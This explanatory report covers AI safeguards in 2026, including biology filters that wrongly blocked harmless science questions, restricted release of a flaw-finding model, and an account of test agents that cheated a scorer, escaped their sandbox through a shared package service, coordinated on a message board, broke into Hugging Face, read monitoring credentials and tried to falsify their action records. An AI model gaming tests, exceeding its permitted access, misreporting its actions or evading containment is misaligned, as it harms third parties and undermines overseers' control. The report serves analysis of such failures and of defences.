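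|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters, separate for input and output | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier, then a costly one | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is in added computation, which is less than 1% for the newest filters and may have been near the original 23% for the earlier ones. The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table, because the rate of 5.1 per million comes from a single flaw in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier filters' rate, attackers would be expected to find about four flaws in that many attempts, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

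No paid attacker found a universal jailbreak (one technique that worked on all eight questions) for the newest version. None had found one for the two-classifier version either, but experts outside the paid programme later did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. So paid attackers' failure to find a universal jailbreak shows only that one is hard to find. Someone who does get past the filter may also get noticeably worse scientific help. Two attacks of the kind that had evaded the earlier filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%.

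Bengio and colleagues reported a much worse figure, with sophisticated attackers getting past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The figure comes from developers' own reports on models released up to July 2025. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker crafts an input to get around a model's safeguards, and doesn't measure the biology filters, but repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of getting past those too. If attempts were independent, a safeguard that stopped 93% of them would still let through about half of the people who tried ten times. Monitoring and account checks are valuable largely because they can stop someone before they make that many attempts.

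In a study of novices by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. However, only 11% of participants had used Claude Opus 4, so the figure mostly describes models without Anthropic's stricter protections.

### Missed attacks and blocked science

So few of a chatbot's users want a biological weapon that even an accurate filter is wrong most of the times it flags a message. Suppose a service receives 10 million messages a day and ten of them are serious requests for help with a weapon. The designers can make the filter stricter or looser, and the table shows three settings with invented but plausible error rates.

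| Setting | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Legitimate messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.5%) | 9.9 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Medium (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.05%) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 1 in 530 |
| Loose (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.005%) | 8 | 2 | 500 | 1 in 64 |

Moving from loose to medium blocks 3,000 more legitimate messages for each extra attack it stops. Moving from medium to strict blocks about 112,000 more for each. Whether the stricter settings are worth it depends on how likely a missed request is to end in disaster. If one in a million missed requests led to a million deaths, each would cause one death on average. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so moving to strict would be worth it as long as blocking a legitimate message did less than about $90 of damage. If the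 chance were one in a billion, the limit would be nine cents. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, and much of the argument between AI companies and biologists depends on this probability.

The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. If 1% of the messages in the example are about biology and all the wrongful blocks fall on them, the medium setting would block one biology question in 20, and a larger share of a virologist's questions.

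Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a filter for biology questions. When the filter flagged one, the system passed the user to an older, weaker model. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported that in July people posted screenshots of blocked questions about mitochondria and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. According to a notice to users, the safeguards were "intentionally broad", which had let Anthropic release the model sooner.

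An anonymous biologist argued against these filters in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist said the filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, but was more worried that Anthropic was making strong public claims about danger on poor public evidence, and that governments might respond with rules that held back research into new treatments. The mixed results of the novice trials give some support to the complaint about evidence. They give less support to removing the filters, because the best laboratory evidence is about models much less capable than Fable 5.

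On 7 August Anthropic released a retuned filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the company's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. It still blocks work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). So the change mostly helped students and patients, and did least for the researchers whose work most resembles an attacker's. Checking who the user is would help those researchers more, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question, and a classifier that has only the conversation to go on will struggle to tell them apart.

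### Models that anyone can download

The evidence indicates that filters do reduce risk when a model runs on a company's own servers. An attacker needs more skill and time, gets worse answers, and may lose their account. Nobody has turned this evidence into a probability of an attack, so a developer can't use it to show that the risk is below a fixed limit. The developer can still measure whether its filter is improving.

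These safeguards protect an open-weight model much less. Anyone who downloads it can run it without the classifiers, and the developer can't check conversations or close accounts. Only the safeguards added during training remain, and other people can undo much of that work. Bengio and colleagues describe attempts to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, which other researchers reversed by training the models further on fewer than 100 examples. Removing the dangerous material from the data before training seems harder to undo, but Bengio and colleagues still considered protections for open-weight models immature overall.

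They also estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If the same is true for biology, the filters on a new closed model delay public access to its level of help by less than a year, unless the developers of open-weight models remove that ability from their own models.

Some developers ask instead whether a release would give people any help they can't already get. Before the launch of a model called Beam, its developer gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or an existing rival, Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial is weak support for that conclusion, because it was small and had one extreme outlier and no statistically significant result. The comparison also has a weakness that a larger trial wouldn't fix. If each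 developer's model only has to be no more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the help available to everyone keeps growing in steps too small for a trial of this size to detect. Once the weights of a capable model are public, protection depends mainly on barriers outside the model, such as the checks gene-synthesis companies run on their orders.

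## Restricted release of models that find software flaws

Software owners can strengthen defences against attack outside the AI model by fixing flaws in their programs once they know about them. In April 2026 Anthropic based a release plan on this. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had trained that was unusually good at finding security flaws, to organisations that maintain important software and withheld it from everyone else.

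Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and that the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, though nobody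 could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. They could scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of their usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. In October Anthropic moved the members into a larger programme, which has three levels of access and takes applications from security professionals.

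### The case for a head start

Suppose defenders get the model today and attackers get an equally good one after L days. Finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix takes R days. If R is smaller than L, the flaw is gone before attackers can find it. If R is larger, attackers can exploit the flaw for R − L days. A general release today makes L zero, so every flaw is open to attack until somebody repairs it. Restricted release makes L longer, but L ends when another developer releases a comparable model without effective safeguards.

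The argument assumes that attackers will find the same flaws as defenders, but they may find others if their model is stronger. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Defenders therefore need a new head start with each generation of models. Anthropic hopes that developers will eventually catch flaws before they ship their software, which would give defenders a lasting advantage. That is plausible for a company that scans every new version, but less so for old programs that nobody maintains.

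### Flaws found and flaws repaired

An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the rating.

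Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched only 75. Anthropic said this was because maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days before a finder publishes a flaw, its count was probably missing some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic released too few details for anyone to check.

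The 90 days have since passed for many of the flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count, which covers all its models and flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers (3,225 without outside review) | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

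Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The time limit explains much less of the gap than it did in May, so overload is the likelier cause.

Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about trust. For each finding it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the text hasn't changed. A match shows that Anthropic had recorded the finding by the time it published the hash, but not that the finding is important. The count of reports can also be too high. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the count fell between October and November because many reports had turned out to be duplicates.

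### Repair times and the lag of open-weight models

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. At this pace, a flaw is closed about two months after it is reported.

The surest way for attackers to get a comparable model is for someone to publish the weights of one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models are on average three months behind the best models overall. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen. The table counts from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April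 2026.

| Estimate | Lag | When an open-weight model would catch up | Time left after an average repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 3 months | July 2026 | About 1 month |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months | August to October 2026 | 2–4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 | 6–8 months |

On these figures, defenders would patch in time any flaw that is reported immediately and fixed at the average speed. But that average covers only flaws that have already been patched, and most have not. Maintainers patched at most about 90 flaws a month, assuming all 629 patches came after the April announcement. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would take about four years. The actual time should be shorter, because some reports are wrong or trivial and maintainers fix some flaws without telling anyone.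 Still, they would have to work about five times as fast to clear the queue within the longest lag in the table.

Companies that repair their own code are much quicker than open-source maintainers. Businesses using a weaker Claude model in a commercial scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched in the whole programme. The head start seems to work for organisations that have both the model and the staff to fix the flaws it finds. Volunteer projects are short of people to check reports and write patches, and a longer delay before general release would help them only if they used it to clear their backlog of reports.

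The lag in hacking may differ from the general lag. British and American government testers tried the open-weight model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack on a company network. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best US models completed 28.5. K3 trailed even though Moonshot released it in late July, more than three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, so Epoch AI's average lag was too short for this skill.

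However, attackers can learn about a flaw from its published patch, then attack people who haven't yet installed it. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. If installation remains slow, faster patching therefore does little good and may do some harm.

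### Removing attack material from training data

An open-weight developer can't choose who uses its model, but it can try to leave out the dangerous ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, as developers do with material about biological weapons. This protection remains when somebody downloads the weights. Training the model to refuse requests offers less protection. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests, even though nobody had yet tried to remove them.

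Removing texts about hacking from training data will probably do less to prevent hacking than its advocates hope, because much of a model's hacking skill doesn't depend on them. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and no developer would remove those strengths from a model it wants programmers to use.

Someone with the weights could also train the model further on attack material and restore some of what the developer filtered out. Filtering may still be worth doing if the model stays nearly as useful to honest users, but defenders shouldn't count on it to give them much extra time.

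### The release and suspension of Fable 5

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. A week later it released such a model, Fable 5, to the public. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many harmless security requests as well as dangerous ones, so that someone who gets slightly past them should reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin wider than in any earlier release.

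At 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own foreign staff, from using either model without an export licence. The company could not immediately check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

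Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the action to a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The action followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

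Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, attackers could still get everything in the Amazon report elsewhere after Fable 5 was suspended. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though it also reports that the government's own testers found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's case is weaker for Mythos 5, because a foreign service that obtained a partner's access would have met fewer safeguards. But the order also took the newest tool away from the defenders the plan was meant to help.

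On 26 June, Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which referred to the risks of diversion "now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. The new classifier blocks ordinary coding requests more often, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence.

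### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed on 26 June, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such a process kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders, and should not become the norm.

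After more government testing, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that the administration had approved it, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". However, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear each customer during the preview. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but its rival had lost its newest products in an afternoon two weeks earlier.

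Less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that its largest GPT-5.6 model was competitive with it on one test of writing exploits. Less than four weeks before OpenAI's report, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would need 6 to 12 months to catch up. A closed model with safeguards is less dangerous than one with published weights, but a plan that depends on one company's restraint has little time to work before rivals have similar models.

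### Who decides who gets access

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic, a private company, decided whose software to protect first, and several of the companies it chose were among the richest in the world. The best defence of the choice is that these companies maintain code that everyone else depends on, so a repair to Linux or a browser also protects people who never had access to the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this work.

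Smaller organisations still wait longest for the most advanced tools. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need them, but by early June about 200 organisations had been offered them, or no more than one in a thousand. Many small hospitals and banks write little software, so prompt updates would help them more than access to Mythos. They are also likely to install updates slowly, which leaves them most exposed when attackers study a new patch. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the homeland security department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

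The order also invites developers to give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and to choose those partners with the government. The scheme is voluntary, and the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licences for new models. However, the order does not change departments' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence.

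Export law probably does not allow this licence requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had long told companies that using software remotely was not an export if the software itself was not transferred. The rule in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the requirement covered every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

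Four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked Lutnick what standard Commerce had applied, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had first had a chance to fix the problem. In July the department's head of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The best argument for such a power is speed, because a government that finds a dangerous model on public sale can't wait months for a new rule. The need for speed justifies an emergency order, but not the department's failure to publish its criteria beforehand. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

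Two possible standards have come out of the dispute. Under the executive order, the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough for the voluntary scheme, but the tests are classified, so outsiders can't check the decisions. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a public scale for rating methods of getting past safeguards. It would rate each method by how much it lets a user do beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would be used to judge, so a government would have reason to set the cut-off itself.

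## The Hugging Face breach and the turn to layered defences

Filters and restricted release protect against people who would misuse a model, but not against a model that does damage nobody asked for before its developer has released it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were looking for ways to cheat in a test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

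### How the agents got out

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which work through a task over many steps using tools such as a command line. To find the upper limit of the models' abilities, the company switched off the filters that stop customers from using them for such work. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents could still fetch software packages through a shared internal service, and they used that service to escape the sandbox.

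In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May. An agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the shared service for any other agent that might have it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. On 26 May, agents used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the ExploitGym test and decided the run could continue.

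On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. After finding that agents had taken administrator control of it, staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board.

Over the following days, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

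Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its staff stopped it, contacted the FBI and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI's staff made the connection, stopped the tests and told Hugging Face. By then, the agents had been able to access the internet for 12 days.

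The damage was small compared with the access the agents had gained. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. An intruder with another aim could have tampered with files that many developers download. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Some of those secrets were credentials for the company's security monitoring.

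### Why they attacked

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment and studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarised the findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The motive they wrote down most often was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could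 already use, accounted for roughly 5%.

OpenAI identified two other likely causes in its own analysis. First, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Second, OpenAI had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. One agent had exploited a flaw to reach a program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received full credit. Such probing became more common as training went on. Alignment had therefore been getting worse for some time before containment failed in July.

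OpenAI called the breach an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. The outside researchers could not fully test that claim, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the damage or the planned repairs. Later disclosures make the claim hard to accept.

### Similar incidents and the September halt

In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. Infosecurity Magazine reported in a headline that Claude had breached three companies. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions in a test run by Britain's AI Security Institute. It used a login token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The institute thought this might have happened partly because it hadn't told the agents exactly how they could use the internet.

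OpenAI kept finding more cases in its old records. On 18 June an agent looking up public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI found this only on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

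The company responded to the July breach by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release while it strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

On 20 September another agent bypassed its network restrictions. It was supposed to identify the author of a blog post without using the live internet. When its searches failed, it probed the restrictions, found a gap and reached a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot a simple question about France as a test, then 18 requests for help with the task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic stop did not work and that staff shut the run down two and a half hours after the alert.

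Asking a chatbot for help does little harm, but the incident happened a month after OpenAI announced its improvements. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that those improvements were insufficient. OpenAI seems to have agreed, since it halted training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. The restart came on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

During the halt, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found. It then said, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it knew of no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This claim is modest, since the agents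 in July had worked for days on routes that were far from trivial. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its safeguards for released products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

### Four layers of defence

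OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out defence in depth, in which a developer uses several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. OpenAI's approach has four layers. Alignment makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful, and containment restricts what it can reach. Monitoring lets people notice bad behaviour and intervene. System-level limits are rules in the software around the model, such as requiring a second model or the user to approve a risky action.

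During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet know how well aligned a new model is. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. Tight containment is no longer practical once employees use a model for their work, because they may give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that OpenAI then depends more on alignment and system-level limits, and monitors for attempts to bypass security or send out sensitive data. After public release, people can connect a model to their own files and accounts, so alignment and system-level limits matter even more. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

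OpenAI therefore relies most on alignment when a mistake can affect the most people. That makes sense only if testing has shown by then that the model is well aligned, and evaluation awareness weakens such tests. System-level limits looked more promising in preliminary experiments. When OpenAI restored the software and standing instructions that it uses for its products, the models' tendency to break into computers outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. The July agents had worked without most of these limits.

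Like OpenAI's biology filter, the monitoring starts with fast automated checks and passes whatever they flag to slower ones. Serious cases go to human reviewers. In August OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. In November it announced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order to do so. If Control Room itself breaks down, no research job can get further output from a model (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). But the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide, and in September the run continued for hours after a person had begun to review the alert.

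### When layers fail together

Layered defences help less than they seem to if the layers fail for the same reasons. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

If 5% of each layer's misses come from one shared cause that defeats all three layers at once, 0.5% of harmful actions (5% of 10%) get through however many layers there are. Each layer also misses about 9.5% for reasons of its own, and all three miss the same action this way a little less than 0.1% of the time. In total, about 0.6% get through, nearly six times as many as with independent layers.

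| Each layer misses 10% | No shared cause | 2.5% of misses share a cause | 5% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 0.10% | 0.34% | 0.59% |
| Four layers | 0.01% | 0.26% | 0.51% |

A fourth layer stops nine-tenths of what the first three let through if the layers fail independently, but only about an eighth if 5% of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats every layer. The developer would do better to halve that 5%, which would stop about two-fifths of what the three layers let through.

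Even a small failure rate matters when there are many agents. If 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70% at a failure rate of 0.1%, and 99.9% at 0.6%. In July one agent's success could lead to hundreds more, because agents posted what they had found on the message board.

The incidents show how different safeguards can come to share a cause of failure. The package service was supposed to keep agents off the internet, but it gave them a way out and a place to coordinate. Once the agents reached OpenAI's internal systems, they could read credentials for the monitoring sensors, so the containment failure also put monitoring at risk.

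People's beliefs can also cause several defences to fail together. Someone who is confident that agents can't get out may leave a gap in the network rules and then dismiss an alert about it. When OpenAI investigated the September incident, it found other agents that had reached outside services in the same way. Its monitoring had rated some of these cases as less serious than they were. According to Mediafax, in some cases reviewers or their tools had treated the agent's failure to get a useful answer as a sign that it hadn't got out.

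OpenAI concluded that every security goal needs several independent controls. After September it blocked the route at two separate levels, either of which should be enough. It also uses its own models to monitor agents and to attack its defences. This is probably the only way to check so much activity, but if related models have the same blind spots, both may miss the same flaw. A developer can't calculate in advance what fraction of failures the layers share, but it can estimate part of it by testing the layers together, as OpenAI did during the halt, instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

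### Safety cases

Somebody has to decide whether the layers together are good enough for a particular model. A safety case can inform that decision with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries, including car manufacturing, have since adopted it. The table sketches what a safety case for a training run might contain.

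| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | No agent in this run will cause serious harm outside the research network. |
| Argument | To cause such harm, an agent must attempt it, get past containment and continue until the damage is done. Alignment training makes attempts rare, containment blocks most of them, and monitoring lets staff stop the rest in time. |
| Evidence | Rates of forbidden behaviour in earlier runs; results of attempts to break out; the share of staged escapes that monitoring caught; timed shutdown drills |
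| Assumptions | Agents have no unknown route to the internet. They behave in tests as they will in the run. Staff answer alerts promptly. The layers rarely fail for the same reason. |
| Grounds for withdrawal | An escape, a newly discovered flaw or a missed alert |

The argument must include the reasons the evidence supports the claim. Failed escape attempts, for example, are weak evidence unless they were as varied and persistent as those a model in training would make. Reviewers can use the assumptions to identify what to check and which discoveries should make them withdraw approval.

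OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce a safety case before they start or continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, under the guidelines a colleague who did not write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, auditors get enough access to check it, and a discovery that might invalidate it should lead to a pause.

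Everyone with a veto under these rules works for OpenAI. In British nuclear power, the operator writes the safety case, but a public regulator can withhold permission. The dissenting report is still a useful check, and the single veto prevents a majority that wants to go ahead from overruling a worried reviewer. Neither removes the commercial pressure on all the reviewers.

The September incident tested OpenAI's existing safety case, which assumed that the model "could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second held for the incident that led to the halt, but monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some other incidents. Because OpenAI had stated its assumptions, it could see that its grounds for continuing no longer held, and it stopped. However, the safety case had not prevented the mistake. OpenAI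 had accepted the first assumption even though agents had escaped by an indirect route only about ten weeks earlier.

### The danger of paper safety

Specialists in older industries have doubts about how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that most proposed safety cases for AI start too late. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power begin the case when they begin the design, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs for deployment, and the argument tends to be that testers found nothing wrong. The paper points out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests.

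They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but omits the reasoning that should connect the evidence to the claim. Developers who borrow the name of a respected method without its substance may produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms what its writers had already decided. Ziosi and colleagues argue more broadly that new safety practices in frontier AI often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it.

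Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had earlier argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right. A team that has to argue for a conclusion will be tempted to collect only the evidence that supports it, which is why the dissenting report matters.

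OpenAI's guidelines address part of the criticism, since they apply during training and require the case to be reopened when there are new findings. But as The Indian Express notes, they cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's internal use or public release. Feakins and colleagues object to this kind of division because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, an accidental reward in training can produce behaviour that does harm only when the model has better tools.

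OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. An approved safety case therefore doesn't yet give the assurance that the name suggests, and is better treated as a record of what the developer believed and why.

### Signs of improvement

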